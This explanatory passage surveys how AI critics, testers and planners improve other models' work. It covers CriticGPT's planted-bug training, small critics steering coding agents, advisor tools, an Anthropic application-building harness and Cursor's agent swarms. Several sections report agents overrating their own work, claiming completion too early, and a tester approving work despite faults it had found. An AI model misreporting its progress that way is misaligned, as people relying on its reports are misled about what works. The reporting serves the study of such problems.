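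Much research mathematics is harder to handle this way because few of the results it relies on have been written in a formal language. Models can do some of the translation. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini Deep Think wrote an informal proof about the physics of charged particles, and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Lean then confirmed that the formal proof was correct.

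People may still find a Lean proof hard to follow. Harmonic's system Aristotle produced one for Erdős's Problem 728, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) then presented an informal version, written with ChatGPT's help and checked by hand. Mathematicians can more easily learn from and build on informal proofs, as Lackenby did with a flawed one.

A formal check also doesn't establish that the theorem is the one somebody wanted. Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution to Erdős's Problem 75 as the website listed it. The website had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts found that his wording didn't express the question he had intended. A Lean proof of that statement would have been valid without answering the intended question.

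## Training a model to be the critic

The critics described so far were general models with instructions, except for DeepSeek's proof verifier and the small critics in CR-Planner. Developers have also trained critics for code and writing. Training a critic requires rewarding good criticism, which is hard to define. A correct critique may be useless to the model that has to act on it, and a very detailed one may amount to doing the task for that model.

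### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI built CriticGPT in 2024 to help people rather than other models. The contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for its training could not reliably spot the errors in its code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT as a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with them.

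1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT has written, inserting subtle bugs, and describes each bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
2. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The ratings, from 1 to 7, cover whether a critique mentions the inserted bug, whether it omits serious problems, whether it contains invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it is overall.
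3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the overall ratings. Reinforcement learning then trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The planted bug gives contractors something definite to look for. They agreed less often about critiques of unaltered code. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, though GPT-4 rather than people judged that comparison.

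Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself. A contractor had already caught every error in the second set, so these were probably easier for people to find. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries.

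A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. OpenAI controlled this balance with a search. The harness repeatedly made the critic quote another passage and comment on it, kept the most promising versions, and collected 28 candidate critiques in all. It then chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages

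Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.7, and that each comment adds m to the score. If m is 0.05, the short critique wins 1.10 to 0.95. If m is 0.2, the long one wins 1.7 to 1.4. Raising m thus increases both detection and false alarms. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training ChatGPT, because testing each one would require a separate round of data collection.

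Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of contractors working alone.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic objected to an answer, contractors who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers to which the critic objected.

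These experiments measured only how well the critic finds faults in short pieces of code. No model revised the code afterwards, and McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ChatGPT improved when its raters used CriticGPT.

### A small critic for a larger coding agent

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics to advise a coding agent while it works. The critics are versions of Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion weights, much smaller than the agents they advise. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the task, the agent's work so far and its own earlier advice. It checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and adds one or two sentences of guidance. It is instructed not to write commands, propose code changes or say where in the code to look. Once the agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, the critic is also instructed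 to prioritize submitting the work.

Training had two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 criticised agents at work on 500 tasks, and the small models learned to imitate its critiques. A model judge rated 67% of a sample of Opus's critiques as both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small critic's. Another 53% of the small critic's pointed in the right direction but were too vague. Only the 4-billion-parameter critic went through the second stage. It wrote ten critiques at each point, Opus selected the best and worst, and the critic was trained to favour the best over the worst using direct preference optimisation.

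The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. Hidden tests check whether the agent's change resolves the issue without breaking anything else. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved.

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | 4B critic, both stages | 8B critic, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
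| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

The best trained critic improved each agent by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, and all six gains were statistically significant. The untrained 4B critic barely helped three of the agents and made GPT-OSS-120B worse. An untrained 8B critic gave repetitive feedback. Of the 354 errors it reported, 330 were failures to verify the work, and it usually advised running a test script, in one case a script the agent hadn't set up.

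The trained critic could recognise other problems. In one task from the web framework Django, the agent kept running an editing command that inserted another copy of the same method. The critic pointed out the repetition and told the agent to rewrite the file in a different way, and ten steps later the agent submitted a correct patch. On another Django task, however, the critic intervened 13 times and kept giving much the same guidance after the agent had stopped acting on it.

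Some of the gain came from getting agents to submit a solution at all. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted on 36% of tasks alone and on 83% with the 8B critic. The share of its submissions that passed the tests fell from 60% to 45%, so its higher score came entirely from submitting more often. A plain reminder from the harness might have achieved part of this. GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini already submitted on at least 95% of tasks without a critic, so submitting more often can't explain much of their improvement.

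Extra computation isn't a general explanation either. With the 8B critic, Qwen3-Next-80B needed fewer steps, and the cost per task fell from $0.08 to $0.03 including the critic. A less visible advantage is that the training tasks came from the same software projects as the test, although none of the tasks were identical, so the critics may have learned facts about those projects. On 300 tasks in nine other programming languages, the 8B critic raised Qwen3-32B from 1.3% to 3.3% and Qwen3-Next-80B from 9.7% to 11.7%, or about six more tasks each. (These are the figures in the results table; the paper's introduction gives larger gains.)

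### When the critic solves the task

Gandhi and colleagues also tried Opus 4.6 itself as the critic, either restricting it to high-level guidance or asking it for detailed, specific instructions that could include code. They made the same comparison for the 8B critic by training it on each kind of critique. The table again gives the percentage of issues resolved.

| Critic | Kind of advice | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
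|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.8 | 20.0 |
| Trained 8B | High-level | 13.8 | 25.2 |
| Trained 8B | Detailed | 12.6 | 24.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | High-level | 26.8 | 38.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | Detailed | 40.6 | 48.0 |

Detailed advice from Opus more than quadrupled Qwen3-32B's score. To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues compared the agent's final patches with the critic's text on 50 tasks. When the critic gave detailed advice every five steps, more than 30% of the patch's lines were copied directly from its text in 23 tasks, compared with one task when it gave high-level advice. The agent resolved 32 of the tasks with detailed advice and 22 with high-level advice.

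In one case, Opus wrote out a function before and after the necessary change, and the agent's patch reproduced the change exactly. Gandhi and colleagues call this backseat driving. A score obtained this way partly measures how well Opus can program, so the fair comparison is with the critic doing the whole task alone, as with GitHub's Rubber Duck.

Copying the critic's suggestions also causes problems when the critic is unsure. On a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, Opus suggested changing some existing code or, if necessary, creating a new class. The agent took the second suggestion and wrote 46 lines around a class that the correct solution didn't need.

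Counting copied lines probably underestimates how much the critic contributes to the solution, since advice can give away an answer without containing any code. In at least one case, on a task from the mathematics library SymPy, even a trained critic with high-level instructions named the file, line number and function call at the centre of the problem, although its instructions forbade saying where to look. Criticising and solving therefore differ in degree, and a rule in the prompt doesn't fully keep them separate.

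Gandhi and colleagues argue that a small critic should give only high-level guidance because it is unlikely to write correct code for a stronger agent to copy. This is plausible, but their direct evidence is thin. High-level training did better by only 1.2 and 0.6 points (six and three tasks out of 500), and they report no significance test. The high-level training set was also larger in the part of the data for which they give counts (4,532 examples against 3,135). The results for Opus are much clearer, with detailed guidance doing better by 13.8 and 9.8 points.

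A developer who only wants the issue resolved has no reason to object to copying, but may care more about the price. With detailed advice from Opus, the total cost per task was $0.34 for Qwen3-32B and $0.24 for Qwen3-Next-80B, compared with $0.03 or $0.04 with the trained 8B critic.

Some critics are trained to rewrite the answer as well as critique it. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, trained one model to write criteria for judging a particular answer. A second model takes one criterion at a time, scores the answer, explains the score, suggests a change and writes an improved answer. GPT-5 judged 73.2% of the rewritten answers better than the originals and 6.7% worse. It compared them only on the criterion that had guided the rewriting, so an answer could have become worse in other ways. GPT-5 had also produced the training examples, which may have taught the critic to make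 changes that GPT-5 rates highly. Since the critic does its own rewriting, the figures don't show whether another model could have used its suggestions.

### Feedback that the reviser can use

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) varied the critic and the revising model separately to find out how much a good result depends on each. They used 1,000 writing tasks from the WritingBench benchmark. In five comparisons, the same model revised the same draft using feedback from a smaller or a larger critic. In four others, a smaller or a larger model revised the same draft using the same critique.

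The table shows how much three measures, each on a ten-point scale, changed when the larger model replaced the smaller one. Critique quality is a model's rating of the critique, made without seeing the revision. Adherence is a model's rating of how well the revision carries out the critique. Gain is the improvement in the benchmark score from draft to revision.

| What changed | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
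|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 8B → 32B, reviser Qwen3-4B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Critic 8B → 32B, reviser Qwen3-8B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Critic 8B → 32B, reviser Qwen3-32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Critic 8B → 70B, reviser Llama-3.2-3B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Critic 8B → 70B, reviser Llama-3.1-8B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Reviser Qwen3, 4B → 32B | same critique | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Reviser Qwen3, 8B → 32B | same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
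| Reviser Llama, 3B → 70B | same critique | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Reviser Llama, 8B → 70B | same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Larger critics were always rated higher for quality, but two of the revisers followed the larger critics' feedback less closely. The gain was slightly higher with every larger critic, by an average of 0.09 points, while a larger reviser added an average of 0.39 points.

The second half of the comparison has a problem similar to the one with Opus. A larger model writes better, so it might have improved the draft nearly as much without any critique. The adherence ratings suggest that larger models did make more use of the feedback, but the comparison doesn't include revisions made without a critique, so it can't separate the two effects.

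Kim and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a martial-arts story built around calligraphy. An 8B critic asked for specific additions, including a former rival for the hero, and the 8B reviser made most of them. A 32B critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's part in the plot, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated the 32B critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the reviser carried out only isolated parts of it. Adherence was 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the 8B critique.

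Kim and colleagues therefore trained an 8B critic on what happened when a particular model used its feedback. The critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the model revises the draft once under each. A judge model sees the whole exchange and gives a score from 1 to 10, called the TAIScore. It considers whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the result still fits the original task. The training signal for each critique is

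(its score − average score of the four) / standard deviation of the four

If the scores were 8, 6, 6 and 4, the signals would be about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the critic would become more likely to write critiques like the first. All four critiques are of the same draft and go to the same reviser, which helps isolate the critique's effect on the score.

They then had an ordinary Qwen3-8B revise drafts that averaged 72.33 out of 100, changing only the feedback it received.

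| Feedback | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the text | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's feedback on a different text | +0.55 |
| Untrained 120B critic | +1.49 |
| 8B critic rewarded for critique quality alone | +1.90 |
| 8B critic rewarded for the revision's quality alone | +2.11 |
| 8B critic rewarded by TAIScore | +2.78 |

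Revising again without any critique produced about a third of the largest improvement. The 120B critic added only half a point to that, while the trained critic added 1.8 points. Revising with feedback meant for another text helped less than revising with no feedback, so the content of the critique mattered.

Matching the critic to the reviser also seemed to help. Kim and colleagues trained three critics the same way, each for a different reviser, then further trained Qwen3-8B on revisions made with each critic. Qwen3-8B scored 75.96 with the critic trained for it, 75.08 with one trained for Qwen3-4B, and 74.62 with one trained for Llama-3.2-3B. The other two revisers were smaller, so the difference might equally come from training the critic with a more capable reviser. Alternating between training the critic and training the writer raised the score to 76.72.

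Nearly all these scores came from models, but human judgments give them some support. Three students compared texts for 50 writing tasks without knowing which system had produced them. By majority vote, they preferred the model trained with the TAIScore critic on 35 tasks and the one trained with the 120B critic on seven.

### Asking a stronger model for advice

A developer can also skip the training and let a cheap agent consult a stronger general model. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) introduced a tool for this. A Sonnet or Haiku model (Haiku is Anthropic's small, inexpensive line) does the work, and an Opus model advises it. The weaker model runs the whole task and decides when to ask for help, unlike in the usual directing loop.

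According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the agent signals that it wants advice but can't write a question. The server then sends the advisor the whole conversation, including tool results. The advisor has no tools of its own and returns a plan or correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long. The agent then continues at a lower price per token than the advisor's.

On 300 software tasks in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. According to a footnote, Sonnet alone ran with "thinking" (additional reasoning before it answers), while Sonnet with the advisor ran without thinking and with special instructions for coding. Turning thinking off probably saved money and may have lowered the score, so the comparison could overstate the advisor's savings and understate its effect on quality.

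The result for Haiku 4.5 is easier to interpret because thinking was off in every run. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Haiku answered 19.7% of 1,266 questions correctly by itself and 41.2% with an Opus advisor. The pair cost more than Haiku alone but 85% less than Sonnet alone, though Sonnet scored higher.

The advisor may give detailed instructions, so these gains could come partly from Opus solving the difficult parts. Anthropic advises developers to test the cheaper model, the pair and Opus alone on their own tasks. According to its documentation, the benefit shrinks as the agent's ability approaches the advisor's, and the service rejects an advisor less capable than the agent. Anthropic also offers the advisor in Claude Code as an experimental feature and warns that it may use more tokens.

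The timing of consultations affects the agent's success. Anthropic recommends that the agent first consult the advisor after looking at a few files but before choosing an approach, and on difficult tasks consult it again after running its tests. In internal tests, reminding Haiku to consult the advisor before its second turn raised its success rate by about 7 points. The same reminder coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points on tasks where the agent would normally have waited until its seventh turn or later, perhaps because the advisor had too little to read. Stronger instructions to consult the advisor raised Haiku's success on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on web research by about 4 points.

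The agent must also decide how far to trust the advice. Anthropic suggests instructing it to change course if a recommended step fails or a source contradicts the advisor. The suggested instructions also say that "a passing self-test is not evidence the advice is wrong", because the agent's test may not cover the problem the advice addresses. This is reasonable when the agent has written a weak test, but it also means the agent can keep acting on a mistaken objection after the code has passed a test.

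## A planner, a builder and a tester making an application

A reviewer that only reads code can easily miss faults that appear when someone uses the program, such as a button that does nothing. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes a system whose critic opens the application in a browser and tries it out. Rajasekaran works at Anthropic, and his post is a developer's account of his own system. Three instances of Claude share the work. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a builder writes the application, and a tester operates it and rejects work that falls below set thresholds. (Rajasekaran calls the builder the generator and the tester the evaluator.)

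### Agents that overrate their own work

Rajasekaran wanted Claude to build complete applications over several hours without human help. One obstacle was that agents confidently praised their own work when he asked them to assess it, even when it was obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can measure quality, but it also affected tasks with verifiable results.

Other researchers have also found that agents overrate their own work. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for a benchmark called ProgramBench and then estimated their scores on its hidden tests. Both overestimated by 20 percentage points on average, and their estimates had little relation to their actual scores on each task. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*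 (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Predictions came closest to the true success rate when the prompt asked agents to look for bugs instead of assessing the work.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests a reason. A wrong field name produces an error message, but a program that runs and does the wrong thing for the business usually produces none. Training may therefore teach agents to treat a task as complete once the code runs.

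To address this, Rajasekaran had another instance do the assessment. It was also too generous at first, but he found it far easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work. He gives no figures for this, but his observation is consistent with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models rate code more accurately outside the conversation in which they wrote it.

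### Turning taste into criteria

He tried the idea first on the design of web pages. The critic scored each page on four criteria:

- Design quality: colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- Originality: the page shows deliberate choices, with no stock components or typical AI patterns such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: spacing, contrast and the sizes of headings are technically sound.
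- Functionality: users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

Design quality and originality carried more weight, because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. Rajasekaran also showed the critic examples with detailed scores, so that its judgements would match his preferences. The critic used Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, to move around each page and take screenshots before writing its critique. The builder then refined the design or started again in a different style. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours.

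The scores generally rose and then levelled off. In one run, the builder had produced a polished but conventional page for a fictional Dutch museum by the ninth round. In the tenth, it replaced the page with a three-dimensional room with pictures on the walls and doorways to other galleries. But Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, so a harness that keeps only the final version can lose a better one.

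Part of the improvement came before any critique. The builder had also received the four criteria, and its first drafts were noticeably better than pages made without such instructions. Similarly, in the Self-Refine word-list task, one clear sentence in the first prompt improved the output more than a round of critique did. A fair baseline would therefore be a single instance given the same criteria.

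### From one sentence to a tested feature

For complete applications, Rajasekaran added the planner and divided the work into stages, which he calls sprints.

1. The planner expands the user's request into a specification. Its instructions ask for an ambitious scope, a description of the product and a high-level technical design.
2. The builder takes the next feature and proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The tester reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a contract for the stage.
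3. The builder writes the code, assesses its own work and hands it over.
4. The tester clicks through the running application as a user would. It also checks the server's responses and the contents of the database.
5. The tester grades the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below its threshold, the stage fails and the builder receives a detailed account of what went wrong.

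Grading each criterion against its own threshold prevents a good appearance from making up for broken functions. In a hypothetical case, a stage that scored 4 out of 10 for functionality and 9 on each of the other three criteria might pass on its average of 7.75, but it would fail if the threshold for functionality were 6.

Rajasekaran kept the planner away from technical detail because a mistake in the specification would spread to everything built on it. In an example from Rajasekaran, the planner's specification for a program that makes video games mostly lists what users should be able to do, such as copying an old project to start a new game. It also specifies some settings that users would see, such as tile sizes of 8, 16 or 32 pixels.

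Such a specification is too general to test against, so the contract supplies the missing detail. For example, one criterion for the game maker was that dragging the rectangle tool fills an area with the selected tile. The tester judges a proposal before any code exists, much as a plan critic does, and later checks the result against the agreed criteria. The builder can't lower the standard once the work proves difficult. The tester also has specific things to check rather than having to decide whether the application is good, and this kind of instruction helped Bohnet's plan critic most. However, a contract doesn't cover faults that neither instance foresaw, and because both instances use the same model, they probably share many oversights.

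### Correcting a lenient tester

Claude was a poor tester in the early runs. It found real faults, then decided they were not very important and approved the work. It also tested features superficially and neglected unusual cases, so subtler bugs got through.

The tester noticed faults but wrongly approved the work, which lowered d, the share of faulty work that the critic flags. More thorough testing alone wouldn't have solved this, because the tester dismissed the evidence it already had. Rajasekaran read the tester's logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from his, and changed its instructions to address them. He needed several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable to him. He doesn't report how often the stricter tester objected to work that was fine.

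After these corrections, the tester's reports were specific enough for the builder to act on without investigating further. The contract for the third stage of the game maker alone had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. The table lists three of the faults the tester found in the project.

| Agreed criterion | What the tester found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the rectangle tool fills an area with tiles | The tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended. A function for filling the area existed, but releasing the mouse did not trigger it properly. |
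| The user can select and delete the points where characters appear | The Delete key needed two values, and clicking on a character set only one of them. |
| A request to the server can reorder animation frames | The server read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error. |

The tester evidently used both the running program and its code. For a bug with the Delete key, it identified the line with the faulty condition and proposed a correction. It still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that users reach only through several menus or steps.

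### Two game makers

Rajasekaran compared the whole system with a single agent. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 and received the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro two-dimensional games. The program was to include a level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are the small images that represent characters and objects), character behaviours and a mode for playing the game.

| | Single agent | Planner, builder and tester |
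|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Planned scope | The requested features | 16 features in ten stages |
| Play mode | Characters did not respond to input | Playable, with some faults |

The single agent's program looked right until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The characters appeared, but the code connecting them to the running game was broken. In the other version, he could move a character and play. That version also had a better sprite editor and could generate parts of a game from written requests to Claude. But a character sank into a platform after landing on it, and one level had a wall too high to jump over. Neither version made clear that users had to create sprites and characters before filling a level.

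One run of each system can't show how often either succeeds. For $200, a developer could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, or told it to keep testing and repairing its program for several hours. Rajasekaran also judged both programs himself, knowing which system had made each, and he had adjusted the tester to agree with his judgement.

The comparison doesn't isolate the tester's contribution either. The larger system also had a planner, separate stages, design guidance for the planner and far more time. The planner alone could explain the wider scope. The working play mode more strongly suggests that the tester helped, because a tester that tries to play the game will notice if nothing responds. But the faults Rajasekaran lists don't include an unresponsive game, so the builder may have got the connection right without the tester's help.

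Benchmarks for complete applications can grade the results more independently. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a browser agent follows prewritten instructions, such as the steps of a typical user's task, and an application's score is the percentage of these tasks that work. The grader in *WebGameBench* (2026) plays a browser game, compares it with a fixed specification, and gives the builder no feedback. If both of Rajasekaran's systems were run on such tasks at equal cost, one tester would help improve the application and a separate one would grade it. The graders are still language models, so both benchmarks also compare their verdicts with human ones.

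No independent team appears to have published a replication of the game-maker comparison. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) recommends using a separate critic and defining in writing what counts as finished before work starts, but it draws on the accounts by Anthropic and the code-editor company Cursor.

### Removing parts for a newer model

Rajasekaran argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. An earlier harness by Anthropic repeatedly replaced the builder with a new instance that had an empty context and a written handover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed these restarts because it tended to finish work too early when it seemed to be running out of context. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Rajasekaran ran the game-maker system without restarts.

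He first tried to simplify that system by removing many parts at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and with it the builder could work coherently for over two hours without stages. He dropped the stages and moved the testing to the end. He kept the planner, because without it the builder started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

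The simplified system then received a one-line request for a music production program that runs in a browser. The table shows the time and cost of each phase.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| Building, round 1 | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| Testing, round 1 | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Building, round 2 | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Testing, round 2 | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Building, round 3 | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
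| Testing, round 3 | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The builder had tested its work before handing it over, but the tester still found central features missing. Users couldn't move recorded clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no controls such as knobs or drum pads. In the second round, the tester found that the record button changed its appearance without recording anything, and that users couldn't split clips. Rajasekaran doesn't report what the tester found in the third round.

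He made a short piece of music with the finished program by writing instructions to its built-in agent, though he considers the program far from professional. Claude can't hear, so the tester was less useful for judging how the music sounded.

The three rounds of testing cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The two rounds of further building that followed cost another $42.77, so testing and repair together made up 43% of the total. A comparison at matched compute would let the single builder spend that $53 on checking and extending its own program.

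### When a tester is worth its cost

With Opus 4.5, the applications were close to the limit of what the builder could do alone, and the tester found significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do many of the same tasks reliably without a tester. For those tasks the tester only added cost, but it still helped with the parts that remained difficult. Rajasekaran concludes that a tester is worth the cost when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone.

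The one-round model from the first section gives the same result, and it also shows how quickly the cost of each repair rises as the builder gets more features right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tester flags half of the faulty features and no correct ones, and that the builder repairs 80% of those flagged. If the builder gets 50 of 100 features right at first, the round adds 20 more. If it gets 95 right, the round adds two. If testing and repair cost an average of $10 for each of the 100 features, each additional working feature costs $50 in the first case and $500 in the second.

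A tester may also help little when the task is far too hard for the builder, because the builder can't fix the faults the tester finds. A tester should help most with tasks the builder can nearly do.

Rajasekaran's evidence for the change between models is mostly his own impression. He changed the model while simplifying the harness, and he reports no run of the music program without a tester. Controlled comparisons of teams with single instances, which a later section covers, are a better test of how the benefit changes with the model's ability.

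*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change for planning in a controlled comparison. It tested four models in the same harness with and without a written plan that the agent kept up to date. The plan kept weaker models working long enough to attempt a change to the code, so they solved more tasks, but at a higher cost. For stronger models, the plan made little difference to accuracy and lowered the cost, mainly by reducing redundant checks after an edit.

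In these experiments, the same agent wrote and followed the plan, so they don't test a separate planner or a critic. The tasks also had definite goals, such as fixing a reported fault. But Rajasekaran's planner had to decide what an application should contain, which may be why it remained useful with the stronger model.

### Planners and workers at Cursor

Cursor arrived at a similar division of labour by trial and error, on a much larger scale. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how hundreds of agents at the company spent nearly a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines. His *Towards self-driving codebases* gives a fuller account of the designs his team tried.

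1. A single agent wrote a plan and worked through it. It lost track of what it was doing and often stopped to announce success when the browser was far from finished.
2. Agents of equal rank chose tasks through a shared file, which each had to lock before changing. Twenty agents did only as much work as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. They also avoided difficult tasks.
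3. A planner set out the work, an executor handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary. Coordination improved, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker.
4. The executor took over the planning, and the team removed the judge because agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The executor then began to do the workers' jobs itself and to claim completion too early.
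5. In the final design, a main planner divides the project among subplanners, and workers carry out the tasks they create. Each worker changes its own copy of the code and sends back a report that includes any concerns. The planners write no code.

Lin thinks the early claims of completion came from giving the executor too many jobs, including planning and code review. The team had also removed the judge before those claims appeared, which might suggest that an independent critic was necessary, but the final design has no judge either.

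The team also removed an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work, because hundreds of worker agents had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors caused similar delays, since one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Lin therefore accepted a small, steady number of errors and proposed that an agent clean up a copy of the code before each release.

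The published browser seems to have needed such a clean-up. A critic writing on the blog emsh.cat got 34 errors when trying to compile it, and couldn't find a version among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. Lin later described the agents' work as almost entirely runnable and wrote that Cursor had never meant the browser for outside use. The critic then built a browser with a single agent in three days. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it has 20,000 lines and can display web pages. This isn't a controlled comparison, because a person directed that agent and the two browsers differ in scope, but it does show that line count is a poor measure of what the larger system achieved.

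In Cursor's next experiment, described in Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, an old and a new version of the system each rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Lin's team graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, and the agents didn't know about these tests. This external check was a better measure than the previous experiment's because it didn't depend on a model's judgement or the designer's taste. After four hours, the new version's runs passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old version's runs passed between 11% and 77%. All the new version's runs later reached 100%.

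The new version had several kinds of reviewer. Some saw a worker's whole transcript, some saw only its output, and others saw only the code. Some used a different model. Lin suspects that this mix improved the quality a great deal, and notes that reviewing costs much less than the work under review. But the new version also had its own system for storing changes, shared design documents and a neutral agent for resolving conflicts, and Lin reports no run without the reviewers, so their contribution is unknown.

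Lin's team also varied the models. The table lists what the new version's runs cost, as reported in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own cheap model.

| Planners | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

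Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so their price had a large effect on the total. The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while the Composer workers under Opus cost $411. The Decoder attributes this difference almost entirely to price, but its chart shows that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, compared with 2.6 billion for Opus and Composer. Fable 5 used fewer planning tokens than Opus, but its workers used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, so a stronger planner didn't make the run cheaper.

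These results compare teams with other teams, and the experiment has no formally graded run by a single instance. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", at costs of $5,153 and $20,057, but graded those results only informally. Even those runs may have used many instances, since The Decoder also describes GPT-5.5 as working "solo" when it filled both roles.

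## A lead agent that directs parallel researchers

Cursor's workers had to write code that fitted together. Parallel researchers are easier to coordinate, because they only read and a director can combine their findings afterwards. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such director, the lead agent behind the Research feature in the company's Claude chatbot. This is again a developer's account of its own product, but Anthropic published the prompts, which show in detail how one instance directs others. ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译] Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的(2025)*, reprints them in English after a Chinese translation of the post.

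### From a question to a cited report

1. The lead agent works out what the user wants and what kind of question it is. Some questions split into independent parts, such as a comparison of three Nordic economies. Others need several approaches to one issue, such as the causes of the 2008 financial crisis. The simplest need a single fact.
2. It writes a research plan and saves it outside its context, because the harness cuts off any context that grows beyond 200,000 tokens.
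3. It writes a task for each subagent and typically starts three at once.
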